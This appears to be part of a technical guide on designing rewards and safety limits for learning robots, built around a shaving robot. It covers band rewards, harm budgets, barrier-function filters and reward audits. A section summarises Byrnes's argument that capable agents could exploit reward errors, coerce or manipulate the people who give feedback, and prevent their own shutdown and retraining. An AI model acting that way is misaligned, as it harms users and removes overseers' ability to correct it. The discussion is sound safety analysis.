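A robot needs a better reward if it presses with 9.9 N because nothing in its current reward favours 2 N. The designer can give the highest reward for a moderate force or height, set a limit on harm that training has to meet, or use people's reactions to correct the reward. Each method adds information about where closer contact stops being better, which the closeness reward lacks.

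### A band instead of a slope

A band reward pays the full amount anywhere inside a chosen range and less on both sides of it. Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues (2025), in *Assistax*, use one in a set of simulated care tasks for training robots:

B(x) = 1 if x is between x₁ and x₂

B(x) = e^(−(x − c)²/(2w²)) otherwise

Here x₁ and x₂ are the ends of the range, c is its midpoint and w is half its width. They apply the formula to force and speed, but it works for height too. Suppose the designer of the shaving robot chooses a height range of 0.1 to 0.3 mm, so c = 0.2 mm and w = 0.1 mm.

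| Height of the stroke | Closeness reward, −h | Band reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 mm | −0.5 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 mm | −0.2 | 1 |
| −0.1 mm (a cut) | +0.1 | 0.01 |

Under the closeness reward, the robot scores highest when it cuts the skin. The band reward removes this incentive because it is highest for the good stroke and keeps falling as a cut gets deeper.

However, the band reward gives a cut the same score as half a millimetre of stubble, because both are 0.3 mm from the middle of the range, though few customers would consider them equally bad. This symmetry also leads to cuts when the skin moves. With the usual standard deviation of 0.1 mm, the robot gets the most reward by aiming at the middle of the band, 0.2 mm, where about 2.3% of strokes cut. The average shave then has four or five cuts, and 99% of shaves have at least one. That is worse than the closeness reward with a penalty of only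 10, which caused cuts in about half of all shaves.

The designer can add a penalty for cuts or raise the band. To keep cuts to one shave in 10,000, the middle of the band must be at about 0.49 mm. A height is easier to discuss than a penalty of 39,000, because a barber can say whether half a millimetre of stubble is acceptable. But the right height still depends on how much the customer moves. A man whose skin moves twice as much has about a 76% chance of a cut with the same band.

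A band also does little to help the robot find it. At 2 mm the formula gives e^(−162), which is effectively zero, so a robot that starts there learns nothing from small improvements. Potential-based shaping can guide the blade down, while the band still determines the best height.

### Force rewards in assistive robots

*Assistive Gym* (Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues, 2019) is an early simulator for this kind of work, with six tasks that include scratching an itch and washing someone in bed. In the scratching task, the robot earns reward for moving its tool close to the itch, making small scratching motions and pressing with less than 10 N. A separate term represents the person's preferences as a sum of penalties for fast movements, spilled food, force in the wrong place and force above 10 N near the target.

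The high-force penalty does not favour a gentler touch when the force is already below 10 N. Besides using this penalty, Erickson and colleagues limited the strength of the robot's motors to make forceful policies less likely.

The default force band in *Assistax* is 1.5 to 3.5 N, which includes the median force that Hawkins, King and colleagues measured for shaving. Under the formula above, a force of 5 N earns 0.04, the same as not touching the person, and 9.9 N earns almost nothing. The simulated people have different preferred ranges, and some accept up to 5 N. *Assistax* also applies a small penalty for each new touch, to discourage poking.

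The scratching task in *Assistax* has another force term, which has a peak instead of a band:

(f/f*)·e^(−f/f*)

Here f is the force and f* is the target, 3 N. The term peaks at the target and falls slowly above it. A force of 6 N earns 74% of the maximum and 10 N earns 32%, while no contact earns nothing. A reward of this shape makes sense if the main worry is a robot that never touches the itch. For a razor, excess force should reduce the reward more than missing contact does, because pressing too hard is the more serious error.

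A force band's influence on the policy also depends on its share of the total reward. Hinckeldey and colleagues say that preferences make up 40 to 50% of the maximum reward, although their table of maximum rewards implies 50% on two tasks and about 29% on the other three. If force accounts for a third of that share, a robot that ignores the force band loses only 10 to 17% of the maximum reward, which it might make up by doing the task faster.

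Their results are total rewards, which don't measure how hard the robots pressed, but they show how poorly a robot can adapt to new people. In one test, the researchers trained robots with five simulated people who cared most about speed, then tested them with 625 others. Performance dropped, almost entirely because the robots failed to satisfy unfamiliar preferences, even though each person's preferred ranges were among the robot's inputs. The gap shrank when the training group was larger or more like the test group. A shaving robot could likewise be given a customer's limit of 1.5 N and still press harder, if it had practised mainly on people who didn't mind more force.

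Shibata, Amaya and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-Guided Contact Retargeting and Generative Partner Modeling for Humanoid-Human Interaction*, use a much wider band. They trained a humanoid robot in simulation to hug people, shake hands, give high-fives, link arms and pat backs. For each intended contact, the force reward is

1 if F is between 5 and 50 N

e^(−0.5(5 − F)) if F is below 5 N

e^(−0.05(F − 50)) if F is above 50 N

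The reward falls ten times more gradually above the target force range than below it, so pressing 20 N too hard lowers the reward as much as pressing 2 N too lightly. A designer could adapt this formula for shaving by choosing a range of 1 to 3 N and swapping the two slopes. The weights would also need to change, because excessive force lowers the reward by at most 0.5 per contact, while reaching the right spot adds up to 5.

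The physical robot succeeded in 31 of 50 trials with a human partner. In simulation, when a simpler reward replaced the detailed contact reward, which included the force band, the share of intended contacts that landed within 15 cm of the right place fell from 74.8% to 40.5% for linking arms and from 53.1% to 31.4% for hugs. But this comparison removes several terms at once and measures where the robot touched, so it doesn't show how the band affected force. The better evidence on force is still *ContactRL*, where a reward for safe force made hard contacts much rarer.

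### A budget for harm

With a band or a penalty, the designer chooses the reward and finds out afterwards how much harm results. Constrained reinforcement learning starts from the harm. Let R be the expected return from a shave and K the expected harm, such as the number of cuts. Training looks for the policy with

the largest R, subject to K ≤ d

where d is the budget. Most training methods can maximise only one number, so engineers usually combine the two:

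R − λ(K − d)

The multiplier λ (lambda) is the price of harm. It does the same job as the fixed penalty C, except that the training program adjusts it. After each shave, the program replaces λ with

λ + η(k − d)

or with zero if the result is negative. Here k is the harm in that shave and η (eta) sets the size of the adjustment.

Suppose the budget is 0.01 cuts per shave and η = 100. Each cut raises the penalty for a cut by 100, and each shave lowers it by 1. The penalty can settle only when the robot averages one cut per hundred shaves, which is the budget.

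In the earlier example, where each stroke earns 1 − h, a starting penalty of λ = 10 per cut leads the robot to aim for a blade height of 0.27 mm and make about 0.66 cuts per shave. The penalty therefore rises by about 65 per shave at first. If the robot keeps finding the best height for the current penalty, λ levels off at around 485, with the blade at 0.39 mm. The designer doesn't have to guess the final penalty in advance.

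A budget is also harder to weaken by accident than a fixed penalty. If the designer doubles the closeness reward, the penalty per cut rises to about 970 under the budget, and the robot still makes one cut per hundred shaves. If the penalty were fixed at 485, the same change would roughly double the number of cuts.

The penalty has to rise before it protects anyone, though, and it rises because the robot cuts people. Training it this way is acceptable in simulation or on a dummy. The budget also covers only recorded harm. If the robot's camera detects one cut in ten, the penalty may stop rising when the robot makes one real cut every ten shaves, because the records show one cut every hundred shaves, which is within budget.

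Even with perfect records, a limit on average harm does not limit the worst stroke. Counting cuts treats a nick and a gash as equal, so suppose the designer measures depth instead and limits the average to 0.01 mm per shave. A robot meets this limit if it makes a 0.1 mm nick every ten shaves, a 1 mm cut every hundred, or a 10 mm cut every thousand. The average is the same in all three cases, but a 10 mm cut to the throat could kill the customer.

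The budget does limit how often severe harm can happen. If the total depth of cuts averages at most 0.01 mm per shave, no more than one shave in 300 can have cuts totalling 3 mm, since those shaves alone would use up the budget. A barbershop with 20 customers a day could still have one such shave every 15 days.

A stricter approach limits the average cut depth over the worst 1% of shaves, a measure known as conditional value at risk. This average is 0.1 mm for the robot that makes small nicks and 1 mm for the one that makes 1 mm cuts, so a limit of 0.1 mm would rule out the second robot. But the robot that makes a 10 mm cut in every thousandth shave also averages 1 mm, because nine of its ten worst shaves in a thousand have no cut. The measure therefore can't distinguish it from the robot that regularly cuts 1 mm deep. To rule out a 10 mm cut, the designer needs a limit on every stroke.

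### The written reward as evidence

To choose a band or a budget, the designer has to know which harms matter. Inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, allows for a designer who has overlooked something. The robot treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer meant and considers other rewards that could explain it. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each candidate is proportional to

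P(written reward | candidate) × P(candidate)

The first factor is high if the written reward leads to behaviour that scores well under the candidate in the situations the designer had in mind. The second is how likely the candidate seemed beforehand.

Suppose the designer wrote the closeness reward −h while working with a simulator in which the blade could not go lower than 0.1 mm. Two candidates for the intended reward are that closer is always better, and that closer is better but every cut subtracts 1,000. In that simulator, both are highest at 0.1 mm, so the written reward is equally good evidence for either. If the robot started with a 1% probability that cuts carry the penalty, seeing the written reward leaves that probability at 1%.

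Now the robot meets a real face, where it could make a cut 0.1 mm deep. The cut earns 0.1 under the first candidate, which is the written reward, and loses about 1,000 under the second. The robot is 99% sure that the written reward is right, but the average weighted by probability is −9.9, so it avoids the cut.

However, averaging the plausible rewards is not cautious enough when the skin moves. A 1% chance that the penalty for a cut is 1,000 has the same effect as a certain penalty of 10, which is too small to prevent frequent cuts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had their agent plan for the worst of the plausible rewards. In their tests in small grid worlds, agents avoided lava, a terrain absent when the designer chose the reward. For the shaving robot, planning this way means acting as though the penalty for every cut is 1,000, which reduces the shaves with a cut to one in 215.

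The same caution could make the robot leave hair around a mole or a scar if its training faces had none. That mistake is reasonable because someone can finish the patch by hand. A more serious limitation is that the robot can guard only against harms that at least one candidate reward penalises. If every candidate depends on stubble length alone, the robot cannot infer that cuts are bad.

The method can also lead the robot to the wrong conclusion if it assumes the wrong thing about what the designer considered. Suppose the simulator let the blade go below the skin, but the designer never looked at what happened there. The closeness reward would have produced deep cuts in that simulator, and a designer who knew this and minded cuts would be unlikely to have chosen it. The robot would therefore treat the designer's oversight as evidence that cuts are acceptable.

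### Letting the customer correct the reward

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose using people's feedback to keep correcting the reward while the agent learns. They criticise rewards based on "human prejudgement", where an expert rates an action without seeing its consequences, because an agent trained this way cannot discover a better strategy if the expert doesn't recognise its value. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure consequences, such as exam results for a language tutor or a person's report of how a cake tasted.

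By this standard, a barber who rates a proposed stroke is prejudging it. A man's report of how his face feels the morning after a shave is a grounded reward, and so were the appearance scores for the peeling robot, because people scored finished peels.

In one possible approach that Silver and Sutton sketch, a neural network calculates the reward from many measurements, and the user's feedback changes how it combines them. If someone asks to get fitter, the reward might initially depend on heart rate, sleep and steps. If that person later reports being dissatisfied, the network adjusts how much each measurement counts. User feedback provides the overall goal, and the measurements give the agent something to learn from between reports. Silver and Sutton expect a small amount of human data to support a large amount of learning, and they suggest that the reward could adapt "to identify and correct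 any misalignment".

For the shaving robot, the network might combine stubble length, force and skin redness. If the first customers say that their faces sting, it gives more weight to force. The reward would then account for discomfort, which the original task reward left out, without anyone having to foresee it. One report per customer could adjust the reward for all 200 strokes of each later shave. As with the multiplier, someone has to be hurt before the correction happens, but here the penalty for harm stops rising when customers stop complaining rather than when the robot meets a stated limit.

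Steve Byrnes, the safety researcher who also replied to Turner, thinks the proposal would fail with powerful agents. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he argues that any such reward will have errors that a capable agent can exploit. If the reward depends on steps recorded by a wearable tracker, the agent could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If it depends on the user's feedback, the agent could force the user to give good feedback.

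Byrnes argues that the two-level design may not avoid this problem. He imagines a system that uses feedback to set the weights on 100 different signals. If every combination in this "100-dimensional snake pit", as he calls it, leads a powerful agent to behave dangerously, then a better way of choosing between them doesn't help.

Silver discussed this kind of worry on a DeepMind podcast that Byrnes quotes. He suggested that a system whose overall goal was human well-being would change course when it began to cause distress, though he said he didn't claim to have the answers. Byrnes replies that an agent could also increase its reward by making people show fewer signs of distress.

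He accepts that designers can usually repair today's agents by switching them off, changing the reward and training them again. He expects this to stop working once an agent can plan well enough to anticipate the repair and prevent it. His claim is therefore about future agents that rely much more on reinforcement learning than current language models do. He thinks a solution probably exists but nobody has found one.

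The main question is whether any available reward is good enough for the particular agent. For a robot that only chooses blade heights, one probably is. A reward that combines a force band with a large penalty for cuts still has faults, but this robot can't threaten a customer or stop an engineer from changing its reward. Silver and Sutton's method is a reasonable way to improve such a robot, as long as something else prevents serious injuries while it learns.

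Even this robot could exploit the feedback without planning to. Suppose customers rate the shave as they leave the chair, but their skin starts to sting an hour later. The ratings would favour the closest shave, and the network would learn to put less weight on force. Customers with bad cuts might also leave without giving a rating, so the feedback would come mostly from people who had no complaint. A designer could reduce both problems by also asking every customer for a rating the next day.

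Byrnes's objection is stronger for a robot that runs on a capable language model and talks to its customers. It could increase its reward by persuading them that a sore face is normal after a good shave, and their feedback would then reinforce the fault in the reward that it was supposed to correct.

In *Reward Function Design*, a later guide, Byrnes describes the problem as training that fits an agent's motivations to the reward too well, including its errors. One possible remedy is to stop training early, but he thinks the simplest version is too crude, and the shaving robot shows why. Under the plain closeness reward, training keeps lowering the blade. If training stops with the blade at 0.5 mm, the robot gives a rough but fairly safe shave. If it continues long enough, the robot aims below the skin. To stop at the right time, the designer has to know which height is safe, and could then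 have put that height in the reward.

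## Limits enforced outside the reward

A designer who knows the safe height for the blade doesn't have to rely on the reward to keep it there. A physical part can block the blade, or a separate program can check each command before it reaches the motors. The limit applies to every command from the policy, including mistakes that training never corrected. Enough reward can outweigh a penalty, but it has no effect on the limit. Engineers can also test the limit by itself and keep it when they retrain the policy.

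### Guards, weak motors and soft joints

The foil of an electric shaver is a thin metal sheet full of holes that sits between the cutters and the skin. Hairs poke through the holes, and the cutters slice them off. If the foil is 0.1 mm thick and the skin stays flat against it, the height h can't fall below 0.1 mm. The plain closeness reward of −h, which gave +200 for a shave of deep cuts, can then total at most −20, the score of the excellent shave described earlier. The reward is still faulty, but the robot can no longer reach the heights where the fault matters.

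A foil needs no sensor or software. It also rests on the skin, so it keeps the cutters at the same distance when the man swallows. But skin bulges slightly into the holes, and more under pressure, so the closeness reward still favours pressing hard. A torn foil also exposes the cutters. A safety razor protects less because its edge touches the skin, and its guard only limits how far the edge sticks out.

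Limiting the torque of a robot's motors limits how hard it can push. In *Acceptance of Industrial Collaborative Robots by People With Disabilities in Sheltered Workshops*, researchers set an industrial arm's maximum torque to 25 newton-metres, which allows a push of about 31 N at 0.8 m from the joint. At half that distance it would allow about 62 N, so they positioned the robot so that its lever arm was longest, and its push therefore weakest, when it came closest to the person. Someone can change a torque setting like theirs, but a motor too weak to exceed the limit doesn't need one.

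Springs in the joints make contact softer. A program made the arm in the earlier calculations behave like a spring, but a real spring gives way even if the program crashes. Weak motors and soft joints offer little protection from a bare razor, because it can cut with very little force.

A robot's workspace can also be restricted. *Safely and autonomously cutting meat with a collaborative robot arm* describes a restricted workspace that keeps the robot's knife away from people. A person may still reach in, so the researchers also began testing sensors on the knife to detect contact. For a shaving robot, a boundary can protect the eyes and ears but not the cheek, which has to be inside the workspace.

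### A speed limit that tightens near the skin

A bare blade has no guard to fix its smallest height, so a safety filter has to do it by correcting the policy's commands. Many filters use a control barrier function, which gives every state a number that is zero or more if the state is safe and negative if it is not. For a razor that must stay out of the skin, this number can be the height h. In the form that *CBF-RL* uses, the filter allows only actions that satisfy

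dh/dt ≥ −αh

The left side is the rate at which the height changes, and α (alpha) is a constant that the designer chooses. If the face is still, the height falls at the blade's approach speed v, so the rule becomes

v ≤ αh

With α = 5 per second, the blade may approach at 10 mm/s when it is 2 mm from the skin and at 1 mm/s when it is 0.2 mm away. If it always moves at the limit, it takes about 0.46 seconds to get from 2 mm to 0.2 mm and never reaches the skin. To keep the blade at least 0.1 mm away, the designer replaces h with h − 0.1.

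The filter changes each command as little as possible. Suppose that at 2 mm from the skin, the policy commands 30 mm/s toward the skin and 20 mm/s along the cheek. The filter reduces the first speed to 10 mm/s and leaves the second unchanged.

A moving blade can't stop at once, so a simpler rule that lets it move freely and brakes just before the skin could stop it too late. Suppose the robot takes 10 milliseconds to react and can then brake at 1 m/s².

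| Approach speed | Travel before braking | Travel while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 mm/s | 0.5 mm | 1.25 mm | 1.75 mm |
| 10 mm/s | 0.1 mm | 0.05 mm | 0.15 mm |
| 1 mm/s | 0.01 mm | 0.0005 mm | 0.01 mm |

A blade approaching at 50 mm/s that receives a stop command 0.5 mm from the skin ends up 1.25 mm under it. At the speeds the filter allows, the blade can stop in less than a tenth of its remaining distance to the skin.

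The filter also has to check often enough. If it checks every 10 milliseconds, the blade covers at most 5% of the remaining height between checks. But if it checks every half second, a blade 2 mm above the skin could travel 5 mm at the permitted 10 mm/s before the next check and end up 3 mm deep, even though it obeyed the rule at every check.

### ContactRL

*ContactRL*, from December 2025, combines a reward for gentle contact with a filter of this type. The task is to pick a small object, such as a screw, from a person's open palm, so the robot can't avoid touching people. The researchers trained the policy in simulation, using a flat 0.5 kg plate as the hand.

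The reward has four parts. The first subtracts reward in proportion to the robot's distance from the hand and adds 500 when it makes contact. The second is a safety term that adds 50 − F on contact, where F is the force in newtons, and it counts double in the final version. The third discourages abrupt changes in step size, and the fourth encourages large steps far from the hand and small ones near it.

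The safety term has no peak at a moderate force, so the lightest touch always scores best. This suits a handover but not a razor, which needs some pressure. The term also has no sharp drop at the 50 N limit, so the reward favours gentle contact without imposing a limit. A touch at 10 N earns 580 from the contact bonus and the safety term, and one at 60 N earns 480. On those two terms alone, any touch below 300 N scores better than no touch.

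Even so, the policy exceeded 50 N in only 0.2% of simulated runs. The paper reports success in 87.7% of attempts, although its results table gives 87.17%. It compares the policy with two methods that train under a limit on expected harm. Constrained Policy Optimization succeeded in 33% of attempts, with a 2.4% violation rate. SAC-Lagrangian, which adjusts a penalty for harm much as the multiplier λ does, succeeded in 56% and had the same 0.2% violation rate as *ContactRL*. The policy trained with the new reward was therefore no safer than SAC-Lagrangian, but it completed the task more often and moved more smoothly. The researchers had chosen the best of five versions of their reward, and the other methods may not have been tuned as much.

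When they added random variation to the actions, they found that the policy alone could not guarantee safety. Their filter limits the kinetic energy of the moving arm:

½mv² ≤ 0.30 joules (J)

Here m is 0.93 kg, the mass used for the end of the arm. The rule gives a maximum speed of about 0.8 m/s. If the policy outputs a higher speed, the filter reduces it and keeps the direction. The limit is the same at 2 mm from the hand as at 200 mm.

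The paper argues that this also keeps the force below 50 N, but the force depends on what the robot hits. If all 0.30 J goes into compressing a surface that behaves like a spring, the peak force is √(2kE), where k is the stiffness and E the energy. That gives about 24 N on the cheek in the earlier example, where the stiffness is 1 N/mm, and about 77 N on the jaw, where it is 10 N/mm. A hand that is free to move back would feel less force, so the energy limit may well be adequate for handovers, but it does not guarantee a force below 50 N on every surface.

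The researchers then tested the policy and filter together on a real arm. Twelve people each handed over five objects in two positions, repeating each combination three times, for 360 trials. The force perpendicular to the palm stayed below 10 N in every trial and below 7 N in 95% of them. This is good evidence that the combination was gentle under those conditions, but the participants had been told to be cautious, and some moved their hands slightly to help the robot finish. Because every trial used the filter, the results also don't show how much of the gentleness came from the policy.

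### Why a safe force for a gripper can be dangerous for a blade

A force below 10 N is reassuring when a blunt gripper applies it. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work beside people, allows up to 65 N and 110 N/cm² on the face, according to the sheltered-workshop study. *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain* explains that the specification forbids collisions above a person's pain threshold for pressure. This limit suits blunt contact, where pain tends to come before injury, but a sharp blade can cut before it hurts.

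Pressure depends heavily on contact area. A force of 10 N spread over 1 cm² gives a pressure of 10 N/cm², far below the limit for the face. If a razor's edge 40 mm long and a thousandth of a millimetre wide carries the whole force, the pressure is 25,000 N/cm². Even 2 N, an ordinary force for shaving, would give 5,000 N/cm², about 45 times the limit. Men shave safely at such forces because of the blade's angle and movement, which neither number reflects.

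Forensic pathologists rate the force of a stabbing from mild to severe. They typically class the force needed to get through skin and soft tissue as mild (Gilchrist, 2007). *Designing Optimally Safe Robot Surface Properties for Minimizing the Stress Characteristics* (Park, Haddadin and colleagues, 2011) observes that safety tests for robots had mostly measured impact force and head acceleration, which indicate severe injuries but miss bruises and cuts.

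Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues (2011), in *Experimental Safety Study on Soft-tissue Injury in Robotics*, mounted sharp tools on a robot. In one test, the robot moved a kitchen knife at 0.25 m/s toward a target 80 mm inside a silicone block. When the robot did not react to the collision, the knife went in 35 mm. Its speed was less than a third of what *ContactRL*'s filter allows. The motors also kept pushing after contact, which a limit on kinetic energy does not prevent. A blade moving at 1 mm/s has almost no kinetic energy but can still go through the skin.

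Researchers have started to measure how much force an edge or point can apply before it cuts skin. In *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects* (2024), Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues dropped metal shapes onto pig claws and chicken drumsticks. On average, a wedge cut the pig skin at 1,279 N and a pointed corner cut it at 496 N, while the same corner cut chicken skin at 78 N. The force needed to cut therefore depends heavily on both the shape and the skin. Heat treatment during slaughter had toughened the pig skin, so the pig figures may overstate how much force human skin can withstand.

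Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database*, added 1,080 tests in which the metal slid along pig feet. They observed no cuts or scrapes below 0.78 to 2.68 J, depending on the shape. For head-on contact, the lowest thresholds in their database are about 0.05 to 0.09 J, less than a third of *ContactRL*'s budget. These thresholds are for hands and fingers, and the metal was unsharpened. Kirschner and colleagues stress that injury depends on how concentrated the energy is, so a razor would presumably cut with much less energy. For a blade on a face, a limit on height is therefore more useful than a limit on force or energy.

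### What the height limit assumes

The rule v ≤ αh keeps the blade out of the skin only if the height reading is correct. If the sensor reads 0.3 mm too high, the filter lets the blade go 0.3 mm into the skin before it registers a height of zero. The designer can raise the minimum height by the sensor's largest expected error, but this makes the shave rougher.

A learned policy can make such an error worse. Suppose the sensor reads too high only when the blade is tilted. The filter then lets tilted strokes get closer and leave less stubble, so a policy trained with this filter may learn to tilt the blade. Training can therefore produce a policy that exploits weaknesses in the limit, even though the limit is outside the reward.

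The second assumption concerns the man's movement. If his skin may move toward the blade at a speed of up to w, the filter has to leave room for it:

v ≤ αh − w

With α = 5 per second and w = 5 mm/s, the permitted approach speed falls to zero at a height of 1 mm, so the robot can't shave closer than that even if the man keeps still. Raising α to 50 reduces this distance to 0.1 mm, but the motors then have to respond much faster, because the filter would allow 95 mm/s at 2 mm from the skin. With the delay and braking given earlier, the blade needs about 5.5 mm to stop from that speed, so it would end up about 3.5 mm into the skin. The designer would need faster motors or an additional limit on speed. For this reason, *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), an introduction to the theory, treats limited motors as a separate problem.

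Reaction time sets a limit that no choice of α can remove. During a delay of 10 milliseconds, skin moving at 40 mm/s travels 0.4 mm. If the man flinches faster than 40 mm/s, a blade 0.4 mm from his skin touches him before the robot begins to retreat. A foil that rests on the skin avoids this problem, which is a strong reason to use one even with a filter.

A filter can also fail even when its design looks sound. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a filter on six simulated tasks. When the task was balancing a pole on a cart, the filter took effect within the first 20,000 training steps. On two simulated walking and running robots, it never enforced the speed limit during training. The paper concludes that the filter was inactive there because its estimate of the model's error was so large that the constraints had no effect. The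 size of that estimate distinguished the tasks where the filter worked from those where it did not, so a designer could treat a large estimate as a warning.

### Does the policy come to depend on the filter?

A policy that trains with a filter may never learn the limit. At 2 mm from the skin, the filter holds the shaving robot to 10 mm/s whether the policy proposes 10 or 100. Both proposals earn the same reward, so training does not favor the slower one. If someone removes the filter, the blade may approach the skin at 100 mm/s.

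The *CBF-RL* policy that came to depend on its filter had to reach a goal in simulation without hitting obstacles or walls. It succeeded in 98.8% of 1,000 test worlds with the filter on, but only 38.7% with it off. A policy that had never had a filter succeeded in 51.4%, so training with the filter made the unfiltered behaviour worse.

The researchers largely fixed this by adding a penalty whenever the policy proposed an action the filter had to change. After training with both the filter and the penalty, the policy succeeded in 99.0% of worlds with the filter on and 92.7% with it off. With the penalty alone, and no filter during or after training, it succeeded in 91.9%. They argue that training with both lets a humanoid robot work without a filter, which is useful because noisy sensors make filters hard to run on real machines. For a robot with a razor, the gap between 92.7% and 99.0% is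 a good reason to leave the filter on and use the penalty as a backup.

Some dependence on a filter can be useful. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trained policies that choose both an action and how long to wait before the next one. With a filter in place, the policies could safely wait longer and needed 1.27 to 1.84 times fewer control steps per episode. The reward alone could not reproduce this effect. But a policy that waits longer because it has a filter is more dangerous if the filter fails, so a shaving robot should lift the blade away as soon as its filter stops working.

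### What the filter costs

The speed limit adds about a minute and a half to a shave of 200 strokes, which most customers would accept. If the blade lifts to 2 mm between strokes and returns to 0.2 mm at the permitted speed, the 200 approaches take about 92 seconds in total. At a steady 50 mm/s they would take about 7 seconds, but the blade couldn't stop in time.

Accuracy can also drop. In 30 separate reaching trials with *ContactRL*'s real arm, only half ended within 1 cm of the target. The researchers attribute this to differences between the simulated and real arm, and to the filter, which suppressed small corrections near the target. An error of 1 cm may not matter much when a person can move a hand to help, but it is very large for a razor.

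A filter can also stop the robot from finishing its task. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* that filters can make a previously stable robot circle endlessly, drift away without limit or come to rest in the wrong place. Suppose the policy sends the blade straight from one cheek to the other. The filter stops it beside the nose, and the blade stays there because the policy keeps commanding it forward, so the man is unhurt but the shave is unfinished.

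Their remedy is to adjust the original controller and the filter together, which removed such resting places in simulated obstacle-avoidance tasks. The method is for simple linear systems with a linear controller, so it does not directly apply to a learned policy moving over a face. A shaving robot could instead lift the blade and take a different route whenever it stops making progress.

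## What must be shown before a learning robot works near people

Before the robot shaves its first customer, someone has to decide whether it is safe enough, using evidence about the reward, the trained policy and the complete machine. It makes sense to check the reward first, because this takes only arithmetic and puts nobody at risk.

### Checking the reward on paper

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox and colleagues describe eight quick checks, which they applied to rewards from 19 papers on self-driving cars. They studied ten in detail, mostly by writing to the people who designed them. A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a fault, but failing any of the last four is only a warning.

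| Check | A failure in the shaving robot |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The designer adds a closeness reward without showing that it preserves the best policy |
| Wrong order of outcomes | A deep cut scores better than no shave |
| Too much tolerance of risk | Shaving scores better than not shaving even if one customer in twelve bleeds |
| Learnable loophole | Leaving lather on the cheek raises the score |
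| Missing outcome | Nothing in the reward measures soreness |
| Outcome counted twice | Penalties for blood and for redness both count the same cut |
| Trial-and-error design | The designer adjusts the cut penalty until the shaves look good |
| Incomplete description | Nobody has written down how a session can end |

Thirteen of the 19 driving rewards included shaping, such as extra reward for keeping to the centre of the lane. One penalised every lane change, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Eight of the ten rewards studied in detail included shaping, and none of those eight papers explained which part of the reward was shaping and which was the task. The researchers also warn that shaping is called "safe" in the technical sense if it does not harm learning, whether or not the robot injures people.

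"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" tests whether rewards rank outcomes correctly by comparing a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. Anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine rewards that allowed the comparison scored the crash higher, usually because the car earns reward for progress at every step and the crash penalty is too small to cancel it.

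The shaving robot can fail in the same way if it earns 1 − h per stroke and loses 10 per cut. A shave with 100 good strokes at 0.2 mm, followed by a cut 3 mm deep, earns 80 for the good strokes and −6 for the last one (1 + 3 − 10). The total is 74, while leaving the man unshaved earns 0, so the reward favors the shave that cuts him. With a penalty of 1,000, the same shave totals −916, and leaving him unshaved scores higher, as it should.

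To check for a loophole, the designer calculates the reward for a recorded shave by the robot, then for the same shave without the suspicious behaviour. If the robot left lather on the cheek and would have scored lower by wiping it off, the reward encourages the robot to leave it there.

Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and the conditions that end an episode. Without knowing how an episode ends, nobody could have found the emergency-stop fault described earlier, in which the best policy was to cut the man at once.

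The check on trial-and-error design flags nearly all reward designers. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox reports that 92% of 24 surveyed experts in reinforcement learning had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. He also reports that the reward that works best with one learning setup can be a poor choice for another. Training length also matters, because designers probably train the final policy for longer than the versions they tested. With the plain closeness reward, the extra training lowers the blade further.

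### How much risk makes shaving worthwhile?

A reward can put every outcome in the right order and still favour taking too much risk. Suppose a good shave earns 1, no shave earns 0 and a shave with a cut earns −K. If the chance of a cut is p, shaving earns on average

(1 − p) − pK

This is above zero, and therefore better than not shaving, whenever

p < 1/(1 + K)

Shaving is worthwhile at any risk below 9.1% when K = 10, and at any risk below 0.1% when K = 1,000. A designer who wants the robot to decline any shave with a risk above one in 10,000 needs K = 9,999.

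Knox gives a driving example with a reward of 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. The ranking of the outcomes is correct, but a drive with a 10% chance of a crash earns 4 on average, which is more than staying parked earns. The reward favours driving whenever the chance of a crash is below one in six.

The nine published driving rewards did very badly on this test. Seven had already failed the check on order, and under those even a guaranteed crash halfway was better than not driving. The other two set some limit on how often a car could crash before driving stopped being worthwhile. But even under the stricter one, driving was worthwhile for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where tolerating crashes is understandable.

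The effect of a penalty depends on its size relative to the rest of the reward. Under the per-stroke reward of 1 − h, a full shave at 0.41 mm earns about 119 before penalties. With a penalty of 1,000 per cut, shaving scores higher than doing nothing as long as the robot averages fewer than about 0.12 cuts per shave, a rate at which roughly one customer in nine is cut. The best policy cuts about one customer in 215, but if a faulty sensor raised the risk to one in ten, shaving would still score higher than doing nothing.

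A single penalty K cannot cover every injury. If customers would accept a small nick in one shave in 100, K should be about 99 for a nick. They would presumably accept far less risk of a cut that needs stitches, so K should be much larger for such a cut.

The learning program can also weaken a well-chosen penalty. Some programs clip rewards, replacing any value outside a set range with the nearest value inside it. If the range is −1 to 1, a penalty of 1,000 becomes 1, and the acceptable risk rises from 0.1% to 50%. The designer should run the test on the numbers the program learns from.

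A strict risk limit can also produce the overcautious robot described earlier, which never approaches the face. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* suggests starting from a better policy, or starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the robot improves. The second approach, like the adjustable penalty λ, should be used only in simulation or on a dummy.

### Testing the trained policy

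After checking the reward, people have to watch what the trained robot does. Bharadhwaj (2021), in *Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment*, proposes that auditors divide the robot's behaviour into short stretches and mark each one as acceptable or not. A specification sheet then accompanies the robot and lists the share of acceptable stretches for each task, so that users know which tasks to avoid giving it.

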